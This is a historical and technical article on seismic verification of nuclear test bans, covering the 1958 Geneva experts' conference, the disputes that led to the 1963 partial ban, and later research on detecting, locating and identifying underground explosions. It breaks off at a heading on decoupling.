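# The Group of Scientific Experts: seismic verification research before the nuclear test-ban treaty, and its use as a model for AI agreements

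## What the Group of Scientific Experts was, and what seismic monitoring has to do

The Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) was a body of government-appointed specialists, most of them seismologists, who met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996 and worked out how countries could pool their seismic recordings to check compliance with a ban on nuclear tests. It reported to the Conference on Disarmament, the multilateral forum for negotiating arms control treaties (called the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament until 1978, and the Committee on Disarmament from 1979 to 1983). Although the Conference was not negotiating a test ban for most of those twenty years, the Group designed a monitoring system and tried it out in three worldwide technical tests, GSETT-1, GSETT-2 and GSETT-3. When the Conference negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) between 1994 and 1996, the negotiators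 adopted much of the Group's design. The prototype data centre from the last test kept running until a permanent centre in Vienna replaced it in February 2000.

The dates of the experiments below come from Console's *The GSE Story* (2025), a lecture by an Italian member of the Group. The dates from the treaty's last weeks come from IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a retrospective by the international physicians' movement against nuclear war.

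| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 1957 | The United States sets off Rainier in Nevada, a 1.7-kiloton test and the first underground nuclear explosion to keep its radioactive products fully contained |
| 1 July 1958 | A Conference of Experts opens in Geneva to study whether states could detect violations of a test ban |
| 1963 | The Partial Test Ban Treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground |
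| 22 July 1976 | The Conference sets up the Group |
| 1984 | First technical test (GSETT-1) |
| 1991 | Second technical test (GSETT-2) |
| January 1994 | The Conference begins to negotiate the treaty |
| January 1995 | Third technical test (GSETT-3) begins in full |
| August 1996 | The Geneva talks end without consensus; the Group holds its last meeting |
| 10 September 1996 | The UN General Assembly adopts the treaty, which opens for signature two weeks later |
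| February 2000 | The data centre in Vienna takes over from the prototype |

By late September 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It is not in force because all 44 states listed in its second annex must ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, the United States, and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. The monitoring network operates anyway. No country except North Korea, whose last test was in September 2017, has openly tested a nuclear device this century, though the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

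### Why underground explosions are the hard case

According to Console, delegates to the 1958 conference generally agreed that sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris would readily reveal a nuclear test in the air or at the surface, and that sound travelling through the water would reveal a test at sea. But if a device is buried deep enough for the rock to hold in the debris, seismic waves are the only signal that reaches a distant observer, and they travel through the Earth in the same way as the waves from an earthquake. Ringdal (1987), the Group's scientific secretary throughout its existence, considered underground testing by far the most difficult problem in verifying a ban.

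The 1963 treaty made this hard case the normal one, because the signatories moved their tests underground. The treaty hardly reduced the number of tests, according to annual counts by the Norwegian seismic observatory NORSAR. Richards (2000), in *Seismology and CTBT Verification*, puts the rate at about one underground explosion a week from the early 1960s to the early 1990s.

Earthquakes are far more frequent than nuclear tests. The prototype data centre of the Group's third technical test listed about fifty seismic events a day, some 100,000 in five years, and only about a dozen of them were nuclear tests. Anyone monitoring a ban therefore has to detect, locate and identify events. Detection means noticing a signal and working out which signals at different stations belong to the same event. Location means estimating the event's position and depth, and how uncertain the estimate is. Identification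 means deciding whether the source was an earthquake or an explosion.

### Waves and magnitudes

Earthquakes and explosions send out body waves, which pass through the Earth's interior, and surface waves, which travel along its surface. The fastest body wave is the P wave (for "primary"), which squeezes and stretches the rock along its direction of travel, as a sound wave does to air. The shear wave, or S wave, is slower and shakes the rock from side to side, as Sykes and Evernden (1982) explain in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*. Surface waves arrive last, and those that matter most here have periods of around 20 seconds from crest to crest, compared with about one second for the P waves that seismologists measure at long range.

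Seismologists have a magnitude scale for each. Body-wave magnitude, mb, comes from the P wave:

mb = log₁₀(A/T) + Q

where A is the amplitude of the ground motion, T is its period, and Q is a correction for the distance and depth of the source, so that readings from near and far stations give roughly the same number. Surface-wave magnitude, Ms, follows the same pattern with a surface wave in place of the P wave. Having both is useful because a shallow earthquake produces much stronger surface waves than an explosion with a similar P wave.

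Both scales are logarithmic. For waves of the same period, each additional unit of magnitude means ten times the ground motion. Richards estimates that an unconcealed explosion of about half a kiloton would have a magnitude near 4. A tester could muffle the same explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which is known as decoupling. Richards estimates that this could weaken the signal by a factor of at most about 70. The logarithm of 70 is about 1.8, so in the tester's best case the magnitude would drop from 4 to about 2.2.

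### Detection, and why a threshold is a probability

Wind, surf and traffic constantly shake the ground, and a station can detect an event only if its signal stands out from this noise. The Rainier test led to an early dispute over this. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that no instrument more than 400 km away had detected the explosion. After an outcry from scientists, it raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording made in Alaska. But Console notes that this recording had numerous signals of about the same size within a 24-hour period. A signal at the right time was therefore weak evidence that the station had detected the explosion.

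A seismic station can be a three-component station, which measures vertical, north-south and east-west ground motion at one spot, or an array, which spreads many sensors over an area several kilometres to several tens of kilometres across. A wave from a distant source reaches an array's sensors at slightly different times, and a computer can shift each record by the right delay and add them all up. With 25 sensors, the signal grows 25-fold. Noise that differs from sensor to sensor grows only about fivefold (the square root of 25), so the signal stands out five times better, a gain of 0.7 magnitude units. Real arrays gain somewhat less, because neighbouring sensors record some of the same noise.

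The delays that best line up the records also give the direction the wave came from. A three-component station can estimate direction too, from how the ground moves as the P wave passes, but usually less precisely. The treaty's seismic network allows either an array or a three-component station at each of its 170 sites.

Even a good array has no sharp detection limit. Noise varies with the weather, and signals from two events of equal magnitude can reach the same station with different strengths because they pass through different rock. The fraction of events a station detects therefore rises gradually with magnitude, from near zero to near one. A detection threshold has to include a probability, often 90 per cent. For a network, it also has to include a number of stations, because a single detection seldom fixes a location well. Richards describes maps that show, for each part of the world,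 the magnitude at which three or more stations have a high probability of detecting an event.

In a simplified example, ten stations each have an even chance of detecting a certain explosion, independently of the others. The chance that at least three detect it is about 95 per cent. If the explosion is smaller and each station's chance falls to 30 per cent, the chance that at least three detect it is still 62 per cent. At 20 per cent per station it is 32 per cent, which is poor for the network but still a worrying risk for somebody trying to hide a test.

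A government that wants assurance therefore needs to know the magnitude at which it would detect nine explosions in ten, while one that wants to cheat needs to know the considerably lower magnitude at which nine in ten would go undetected. The cheating government would probably also want more than one test. If five tests each have a 30 per cent chance of detection, and the chances are independent, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one is detected. The chances may not be independent for repeated tests at one site, since the same stations would be badly placed each time.

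Detection thresholds also vary by location. The planners of the third technical test expected to detect events below magnitude 3 across large parts of Eurasia and North America, but only those above 3.8 in parts of the southern oceans, where there are few stations. The figure people often quote for the treaty's network, magnitude 4, is a simplified summary of these regional differences. Richards points out that nobody ever formally specified the capability the main network was designed to have.

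### Location

The simplest way to locate an event uses the head start of the P wave. In the upper part of the Earth's crust, P waves travel at roughly 6 km per second and S waves at roughly 3.5. The farther away the event, the longer the gap between the two arrivals:

distance = gap ÷ (1/3.5 − 1/6) ≈ 8.4 km × gap in seconds

If station A records the S wave 25 seconds after the P wave, the event was about 210 km away, somewhere on a circle of that radius around the station. A 40-second gap at station B gives a circle with a radius of 336 km, which crosses the first at two points. A 50-second gap at station C gives a third circle, with a radius of 420 km, which passes through only one of those points as long as the three stations are not in a straight line.

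This arithmetic works only close to the event. Waves from farther away travel through deeper rock, where they move faster, so seismologists use tables of travel times instead of a fixed speed. A distant station often records a clear P wave and little else. A computer therefore searches for the latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin that best fit the arrival times from all the stations. With four unknowns, it needs at least four arrival times, and more to give a believable margin of error.

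The margin matters because a government may want an on-site inspection, in which inspectors visit the place of a suspicious event. Under the treaty, an inspection may cover no more than 1,000 square kilometres and extend no more than 50 km in any direction. A circle of that area has a radius of about 18 km. In the example above, a two-second error in the gap at one station would move that station's circle by 17 km. Richards saw this as a challenge for events below magnitude 4, which may register at too few stations for the data centre's routine methods to locate them accurately. Work in north-western Europe had already shown how to improve such locations, and in 2000 seismologists were extending it to other regions.

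### Identification, and who decides what it means

An accurate location, including depth, helps identify an event. Nobody can place a bomb 50 km underground, so an event at that depth is an earthquake. Richards reports that the practical rule is to set aside any event that analysts can confidently place below 10 km. Shallow events take more effort because analysts have to examine the signals themselves, for instance by comparing body-wave magnitude (mb) with surface-wave magnitude (Ms).

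Verification covers two activities, monitoring and assessment. Monitoring is the collection and analysis of evidence. Stations record data, and the data centre combines it into a list of events with times, places and sizes. Assessment is the judgement on whether a party has kept its promise, which the treaty leaves to governments. The data centre screens events by applying standard criteria to remove those that do not look like explosions, so that governments can concentrate on the rest. It never declares that an event was a nuclear explosion. In a preliminary study of data from the prototype centre, comparing the magnitudes removed none of the nuclear explosions and about 80 per cent of shallow events, leaving the other 20 per cent for someone to assess.

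The centre's modest role has a technical reason as well as the obvious diplomatic one. Richards describes a trade-off between simple methods, which stay the same from year to year and which an analyst can explain to people without technical training, and more powerful ones, which need expert judgement and keep changing as the science improves. Standard screening criteria favour the simple methods. A government is free to use the more powerful ones, together with its own satellites, seismometers and intelligence, and may base a request for an inspection on objective information it has gathered itself.

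Better instruments reduce the need for judgement but do not remove it. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a paper in the journal *Science* from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, compared networks of stations inside the monitored country with the ways that country might try to hide a test. It concluded that verifying a ban would take extensive networks of arrays, that even these could not guarantee the identification of every underground explosion, and that each nation would have to make a political and military judgement about how much risk to accept. A government that fears a single hidden test of half a kiloton will ask for a much lower threshold than one that worries only about a series of larger tests, and seismology cannot be used to determine which fear is reasonable.

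## The 1958 Conference of Experts: agreement on a control system that was never built

In July and August 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to settle the science of a test ban before governments negotiated one. The only well-recorded underground explosion they could draw on was the Rainier test of September 1957. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Rainier event*, the United States had announced the test in advance so that seismic stations could record it. The physicist Robert Bacher, an American delegate, recalled in *The Need for Detection* (1962) that stations at nearly equal distances produced quite different records, and that seismologists knew only roughly what size of earthquake the test corresponded to. The Atomic Energy Commission had added to the confusion with a false statement about the range of detection.

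The conference grew out of a disagreement over whether controls or a test ban should come first. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the United States wanted formal controls before it signed a ban, while the Soviet Union at first wanted testing to stop before anyone set up controls, and thought that inspections without a treaty would help American spies. During talks in London in 1957, British diplomats suggested giving the technical questions to experts, and the Soviet Union accepted. In April 1958 President Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Soviet officials took this to mean that a ban would follow, but the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a ban was feasible.

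Each government chose its delegation accordingly. James Fisk chaired the American delegation, which included Bacher and Ernest Lawrence (a physicist who opposed a ban), with three fairly junior State Department observers. The Soviet delegation, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. Britain, France and Canada joined the Western side, and Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania joined the Eastern side. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account written for the CIA, the Soviets spent the first two days trying to extract a promise that testing would end if the conference succeeded. The West refused, and the Soviets gave way after a day's delay.

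### The system the experts recommended

Underground explosions were the hardest to verify, so they determined the size of the network. The experts accepted only one method for telling an explosion from an earthquake, known as "first motion". An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first P wave should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so the first movement should be upward at some stations and downward at others. A clear downward movement therefore rules out an explosion. If every station records an upward movement, the event may be an explosion or an earthquake with no station where the first movement was downward. The Western experts calculated that identifying 90 per cent of earthquakes would take at least five well-placed stations with a signal strong enough to show the direction.

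The number of posts needed depended on the smallest explosion the network had to identify. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110, spaced to pick up sound waves from atmospheric tests, and wanted to rely on existing earthquake observatories for underground tests. Western delegates objected that a host country could reverse the recorded direction of first motion by switching a few wires. Two young American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that a network able to identify 90 per cent of events down to 1 kiloton would need about 650 posts. The West then suggested aiming for 5 kilotons, which required 160 to 170 posts by Western criteria and 130 by Soviet criteria. The Soviets accepted the Western figure just before the conference ended.

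The experts recommended 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Each land post would have a small array of about ten seismometers, equipment for the other detection methods, and about 30 specialists plus support staff. Posts would stand about 1,000 km apart in earthquake regions and up to 1,700 km apart in quieter continental areas. *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), puts the distribution at roughly 37 posts in Asia, 24 in North America, 16 each in Africa and South America, 17 elsewhere on the continents, and 60 on islands. The Soviet Union would have hosted 15 to 20 posts.

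The experts estimated that this network would identify at least 90 per cent of seismic events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, and locate them to within about 8 km. At 1 kiloton it would detect underground explosions but distinguish only a small percentage of them from earthquakes. Between 20 and 100 events a year of 5 kilotons or more would remain unidentified. Richards and Zavales attribute the lower figure to the Soviets and the higher to the Americans, although the passage of the experts' report reproduced in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* gives a single range, for continental areas only. If these were a tenth of all events of that size, the total was between 200 and 1,000 a year, which means the experts did not know the number of such earthquakes to within a factor of five.

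Inspectors would visit the sites of unidentified events. They would have to search 100 to 200 square kilometres for signs such as recently used mine shafts, and perhaps drill hundreds of feet for radioactive material. Scoville thought Soviet acceptance of inspection in principle was perhaps the most important concession of the conference. But the experts left open who would order a visit. The West wanted every suspicious unidentified event inspected, while the Soviets wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with each member holding a veto.

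When the conference closed on 21 August, the experts jointly concluded that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. The next day, Eisenhower proposed that treaty negotiations begin on 31 October and offered to stop testing for a year from that date. All three nuclear powers tested intensively in the intervening weeks.

### How the agreement came apart

The American series that October, Hardtack II, included several underground explosions. Only two, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at about 20, gave seismic records good enough to check the Geneva estimates. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin what US seismologists had concluded. Background noise obscured the first motion more than the experts had assumed, so the signal had to be three times as strong as the noise instead of twice. The seismologists had also lowered their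 estimate of Rainier's magnitude, because the best stations near the test had recorded unusually strong waves. A lower magnitude for a given yield made a ban harder to verify, because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones and so more of them would resemble the explosion. The Americans now believed that the Geneva network would achieve its 90 per cent only at 20 kilotons, unless governments built many more posts.

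Accounts differ on how much the estimated number of earthquakes rose. The paper that Wadsworth submitted, quoted in Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), put the number equivalent to a given yield at about double the earlier estimate. Richards and Zavales give a factor of ten to fifteen. The higher figure may refer to unidentified earthquakes, which would increase faster than the total if each was also harder to identify than previously thought. Tsarapkin's complaint that the Americans wanted ten times as many inspection groups fits that interpretation. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, soon gave Congress the still more discouraging estimate that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

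The Americans presented the data without proposing a way to repair the system. Jacobson and Stein found several reasons for this. Eisenhower felt the government had to tell its negotiating partners and the public the truth, opponents of a ban could have leaked the findings anyway, and some State Department officials doubted that the agencies in Washington could agree on a reasonable proposal. Wadsworth later wrote that the data "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered".

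A second difficulty arose within weeks, when Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, presented a theory that decoupling could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, more than four times the maximum Richards gave in 2000. By Latter's figure, a 300-kiloton test could look like a 1-kiloton test. A US panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten more likely and proposed improvements to the network, but Latter's theory still did considerable damage to the talks. Soviet delegates asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

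For months the Soviet side refused to consider the Hardtack data, on the grounds that the American seismometers differed from those specified in 1958. In November 1959 it sent its seismologists to another technical meeting, Technical Working Group II. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the historian Kai-Henrik Barth worked through the verbatim records and found that the experts split along national lines over nearly everything, including the American seismometer, which no Soviet scientist defended and no American criticised.

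Their argument over Blanca's magnitude shows how this worked. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to exclude stations 1,100 to 2,500 km from the explosion. He had a physical reason, since a zone of slower rock in the upper mantle weakens the waves that arrive at roughly those distances. He also wanted to drop two Californian stations with unusually low readings. The Americans insisted on using all the data. They arrived at a magnitude of 4.8 and the Soviets at 5.1. From this and similar choices came two formulas for the magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

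American: M = 3.65 + log₁₀ Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

At 20 kilotons the formulas give nearly the same magnitude, 4.95 and 5.07. At 1 kiloton, where the logarithm is zero, they differ by 0.55. Earthquakes are roughly ten times as common one magnitude unit lower, so a difference of 0.55 changes their number by a factor of about 3.5. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans later estimated 25,000. The Soviets first estimated 7,400, which is close to the American figure divided by 3.5, and then 3,000.

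The experts could not agree on criteria for inspections either. The Soviets wanted to inspect only events with positive signs of an explosion, and the Western delegates replied that seismology offered no such signs. The meeting ended in December without a joint statement. Each of the three delegations attached its own views to a report of the proceedings.

### The inspection quota and the treaty of 1963

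In February 1960 the United States proposed a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which it equated with about 20 kilotons, with inspections of 30 per cent of unidentified events. It expected this to mean about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets accepted the threshold the next month, on condition that nobody tested below it either, but did not say how many inspections they would allow, which they considered a political matter. By 1961 they were offering three. They resumed testing that September, and the Geneva negotiations ended in January 1962.

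Meanwhile, American research showed that the problem was smaller than previously thought. Seismologists working for Project Vela, the US research programme on test detection, found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, rather than the 100 estimated earlier. They expected 10 to 15 events above that level to remain unidentified. In 1962 the United States abandoned the threshold, and in August it and Britain offered a choice of two draft treaties. One would have banned all tests, with inspections. The other covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and at sea, and required no international control system. The Soviets rejected both drafts.

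After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both governments became more flexible. In an exchange of letters, President Kennedy asked for 8 to 10 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev would accept 2 to 3. In separate talks, the two governments discussed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes". When those talks ended in January 1963, the Americans thought seven stations in the Soviet Union might be enough, and the Soviets would agree to three.

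Seismology could not settle the number of inspections. The American negotiator Arthur Dean expected 50 to 75 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union if there was no magnitude threshold. If one secret test was among 60 such events and inspectors chose at random, ten visits would give them a one-in-six chance of visiting the right site, and three visits a one-in-twenty chance. The inspecting side would presumably choose better than at random, but its inspectors might reach the right site and find nothing. Whether these odds would deter a government depends on what it would gain from the test and what it would lose if caught.

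Kennedy also had to consider the Senate, where a comprehensive ban probably lacked a two-thirds majority even if he and Khrushchev could agree on a number of inspections. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, and for the first time he did not also ask for a moratorium on them. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, still tried for a comprehensive ban in Moscow. His delegation included one seismologist, Frank Press, but Soviet officials said their seismologists were out of town or unavailable, and after a few days the Americans gave up.

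Negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, on 25 July. It has no verification provisions because the parties assumed each could monitor the others from outside their territory. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on an extensive programme of underground tests, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

### Thin evidence or a political dispute?

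One explanation for the failure is that the experts of 1958 had too little data to support the system they recommended. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, whom UNIDIR quotes, considered their scheme scientifically untenable because it relied on seismic data from a single test. Jacobson and Stein point out that the experts recommended 170 posts with data from only one underground test, but declined to recommend a system for high-altitude explosions, for which they had no test data.

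First motion also proved unreliable, because P waves often emerge so gradually from the noise that nobody can tell which way the ground moved first. In December 1961, Gnome, an American 3-kiloton explosion in salt, produced stronger signals than the 5-kiloton Logan had. Seismologists calculated Gnome's depth as about 130 km, but it was actually about 350 metres. Under rules the Soviet Union had proposed in 1960, the calculated depth would have exempted Gnome from inspection.

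In the long run, better data showed that the Geneva network would have performed better than advertised, which counts against the idea that overpromising was the problem. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network could have monitored the whole world down to about magnitude 3, below the magnitude 4 that the United States wanted. The pessimistic revision of 1959 proved badly wrong. Romney had assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He had also counted 100 to 500 indistinguishable events a year in the Soviet Union and China, but seismologists of the early 1970s found approximately none.

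The 1958 experts were lucky in this, because they had hardly considered the method that eventually worked, which was to compare body waves with surface waves. But their evidence was so thin that two more explosions could overturn the agreement.

The other explanation is that the technical dispute was a proxy for a political one. Barth found that each expert's position in 1959 matched his nationality, which is strong evidence for this. But he found no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans were instructed to emphasise disagreement. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a ban, defended the decoupling theory alongside Latter, who opposed one.

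The Soviet delegation had also changed its position in response to data in 1958. It gave up its own, more optimistic figures for how far the sound of a test carries after Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations. Politics had so much influence up to 1959 because there were usable seismic records from only a handful of underground explosions. Both sides could defend their readings of this evidence in good faith, and each chose the reading that suited its government.

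The political explanation is stronger for the years after that. The seismic evidence improved between 1960 and 1963, and the United States reduced its demands partly as a result. The Soviet Union had shown interest in two to three inspections but still objected to foreigners on its territory. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing however good seismic detection became.

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the capability the United States wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. Using a new worldwide set of standard stations, seismologists could recognise 90 per cent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more as earthquakes because they were deeper than 30 km or more than 25 km out to sea. They could identify the rest by comparing body-wave and surface-wave magnitudes. With some extra stations in Eurasia, these methods would have been adequate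 for monitoring a ban on tests above magnitude 4.75.

Seismologists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers, published a broadly similar assessment in SIPRI's *Seismic Methods for Monitoring Underground Explosions* (1969). According to Console's summary, they thought tests of 10 kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere and tests of 1 to 10 kilotons were detectable in most regions, but they had trouble with tests below 1 kiloton. A government that wanted assurance against the smallest tests could therefore still object. The American government's 1963 requirement had been less strict, but no ban followed when seismologists met it. Governments took up a comprehensive ban again only briefly in the late 1970s, and multilateral negotiations did not begin until 1994.

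## National research from 1959 to 1990: telling explosions from earthquakes and measuring their size

The methods that allowed monitoring to meet the 1963 requirement came largely from research that the US government began funding while the Geneva talks were running into trouble. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists then worked at only a few dozen institutions worldwide. They kept their records on paper, rarely showed them to outsiders, and had no single instrument that could record both strong and weak signals. Fewer than 30 of the stations that detected the Blanca and Logan explosions in 1958 had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude.

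James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed the panel under Lloyd Berkner to look for remedies, and it reported in March 1959. For the Geneva network it proposed 100 seismometers at each control post instead of ten, and unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions, which it expected to identify 98 per cent of 1-kiloton events. For the longer term it recommended modern instruments at 100 to 200 existing observatories, seismometers in deep boreholes, computer analysis of waveforms, and a series of chemical and nuclear explosions for research. The improvements would cost about $18 million a year, and the explosions another $12 million in each of two years. Support for pure seismology in the United States had been about $0.7 million a year. The government spent what the panel recommended on seismology, but not on the nuclear explosions.

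The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) ran the programme as Vela Uniform, the part of Project Vela that dealt with underground tests. Its most widely used product was the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey installed the same equipment at about 125 stations, most of them abroad. Every station recorded continuously on photographic paper in the same format, so seismologists could compare an event's signals across continents without first working out how the instruments differed.

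Barth argues that this money remade seismology, and the record supports him. The standard network's earthquake data helped establish the theory of plate tectonics in the 1960s. *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), by an expert panel of the US National Research Council, found that almost all the key concepts of seismic monitoring had originated at universities, often with Defense Department funding. The military purpose also influenced what seismologists neglected. After 1963 the United States monitored large Soviet tests from outside Soviet territory, so research concentrated on signals that had travelled more than 2,000 km. Interest in the stronger but more complicated waves recorded closer to an explosion faded until the prospect of stations inside the Soviet Union revived it.

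### Arrays in Norway

Norway's geology made it a good place to record Soviet tests. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes how the American and Norwegian governments agreed in June 1968 to build a large array in south-east Norway at ARPA's expense. The array had 22 groups of instruments, each about 8 km across, spread over an area 110 km wide. Each group had six short-period seismometers for P waves and one long-period instrument for surface waves. With 132 short-period sensors, the ideal gain over a single sensor would be the square root of 132, or about 11.5, equivalent to slightly more than one unit of magnitude. In July 1970 a Norwegian research council set up NORSAR to run the array.

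In 1976 ARPA decided to fund single stations around the world and shrink the NORSAR array. NORSAR's staff and American colleagues then designed a much smaller array, NORESS, to record high-frequency signals from events up to 3,000 km away. High-frequency waves change shape over short distances, so an array can add them up usefully only if its sensors are close together. NORESS opened in 1985 and became the model for small arrays in many other countries. That July it recorded a Soviet explosion of only a quarter of a kiloton, 3,800 km away, with a signal about 30 times as strong as the noise, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). The advisory panel for this study, written for the US Congress, included both university seismologists and staff of the nuclear weapons laboratories.

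### Location and depth

By the 1980s detection was no longer the main obstacle. The table gives the Office of Technology Assessment's estimates of how many earthquakes a monitoring network had to identify each year. The estimates are based on a ten-year global study by Ringdal.

| Body-wave magnitude (mb) at or above | Soviet land areas | Soviet Union, including offshore | World |
|---|---|---|---|
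| 2.5 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 170,000 |
| 3.0 | 1,400 | 4,200 | 59,000 |
| 3.5 | 500 | 1,500 | 21,000 |
| 4.0 | 183 | 550 | 7,500 |
| 4.5 | 67 | 200 | 2,700 |
| 5.0 | 23 | 70 | 950 |

The land figures are only a third of the Soviet total because most of the earthquakes were under the sea, mainly off the Pacific coast. An event at sea without the loud underwater sound of an explosion is an earthquake.

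Depth rules out many of the remaining events as explosions. Some of the P wave's energy travels upwards, reflects off the surface above the source and follows the direct wave to distant stations. The delay between the two gives the depth. If the rock carries P waves at 6 km per second, a source 15 km down produces a delay of about five seconds, since the reflected wave travels an extra 30 km. For a source 1 km down, the delay is only a third of a second, which is shorter than one cycle of a typical P wave, so the two signals overlap and the depth remains uncertain.

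The deepest nuclear test up to 1988 was about 2.5 km down. The Office of Technology Assessment treated any event confidently located deeper than 15 km as an earthquake. Richards reports that later practice used a less cautious limit of 10 km. The Office estimated that location and depth together could identify more than 90 per cent of all seismic events in the Soviet Union. Depth can be used for small events as well as large ones if enough stations record them clearly, but it cannot distinguish a nuclear test from a mining blast.

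### Comparing body waves with surface waves

For shallow events on land, the most reliable way to tell explosions from earthquakes is to compare body-wave magnitude (mb), which is measured from short waves, with surface-wave magnitude (Ms), which is measured from long ones. An earthquake has a higher Ms than an explosion with the same mb, for two reasons. An explosion pushes outward evenly and produces mainly P waves, whereas the slip in an earthquake produces mostly shear waves, with P waves only about a fifth as strong. The fault that slips is also much larger than the cavity around an explosion, and a larger source sends out longer waves.

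Seismologists discovered from records that explosions produce smaller surface waves than earthquakes of the same mb. In 1963 Brune and two colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions that had produced short-period waves of the same size. Most of the earthquakes had surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from any explosion. Liebermann and Pomeroy later measured an Ms of 3.9 for an American test in the Aleutian Islands. An earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1, with surface waves about 160 times larger. The gap was smaller in Nevada, where a 1971 study found that earthquakes had surface waves about six times as large as those from explosions of the same mb, a difference of 0.8 units in Ms. The two groups remained distinct down to magnitudes below mb 4. Because the gap varies by region, the method works best when events are compared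 with earlier earthquakes and explosions from the same region.

Other promising ideas failed. The Harvard seismologist Don Leet noticed that explosions often produced a P wave with no visible S wave, but many later explosions did produce S waves. Theorists also predicted that explosions would make hardly any waves that shake the ground sideways, but some explosions in the early 1960s made strong ones. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, seismologists afterwards gave little weight to a purely theoretical method until it had passed tests on real earthquakes and explosions.

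Published success rates for the magnitude comparison can overstate its reliability. In one study, researchers at Livermore combined it with several other measurements and correctly separated all the American explosions and earthquakes for which they had both magnitudes. This excluded events whose surface waves were too weak to measure. Explosions are especially likely to be excluded, because the method identifies them by their weak surface waves. Stations outside the country where an event occurs often cannot record its surface waves if it is below mb 4.5. Signals from other events also hide the surface waves of 10 to 20 per cent of small events, although a second station nearby can often make up for this.

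Using all the methods together, the Office of Technology Assessment cautiously estimated that a network outside the Soviet Union could identify 90 per cent of events there at mb 4.0 or above. About 18 of the 183 earthquakes a year on Soviet land would remain unidentified by routine seismic methods, but any particular explosion of that size would have only a one-in-ten chance of escaping identification. With stations inside the country, the estimated threshold fell to mb 3.5. Many experts thought 3.0 was achievable, while others were unwilling to extrapolate from limited American data to a Soviet network that did not yet exist.

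### High frequencies at short range

Seismologists needed a method for events too small to produce measurable signals thousands of kilometres away. At regional distances, up to about 2,000 km, P and S waves travel through the crust and the top of the mantle and keep more of their high frequencies. Explosions generate P waves more effectively than S waves, so the ratio of P-wave to S-wave strength should be higher for an explosion than for an earthquake.

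Early trials of high-frequency methods on small Nevada explosions and nearby earthquakes were partly discouraging. Some seismologists blamed the instruments or the rock of the western United States, which weakens high frequencies. Others thought the trials had exposed a basic limit of seismology at low magnitudes. Research in the 1990s supported the first view. Richards reports that high-frequency ratios separated small explosions from shallow earthquakes down to magnitude 3 and possibly lower. In a preliminary trial on data from the Group's prototype centre, the ratios screened out more than 60 per cent of events of magnitude 3.5 or above. The remaining events needed another method, and the screening would need adjusting from region to region.

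These ratios do not reliably distinguish chemical explosions from nuclear ones, because the two produce similar signals. In the 1980s about 20 American mines regularly set off blasts of around 0.2 kilotons. Miners usually fire a large blast as a sequence of small charges with short delays between them, which breaks the rock more efficiently and leaves a recognisable pattern in the signal. A blast without that pattern might still be chemical, so seismologists looked to notification and inspections to deal with the largest chemical blasts.

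### Decoupling: the physics and the Mississippi tests

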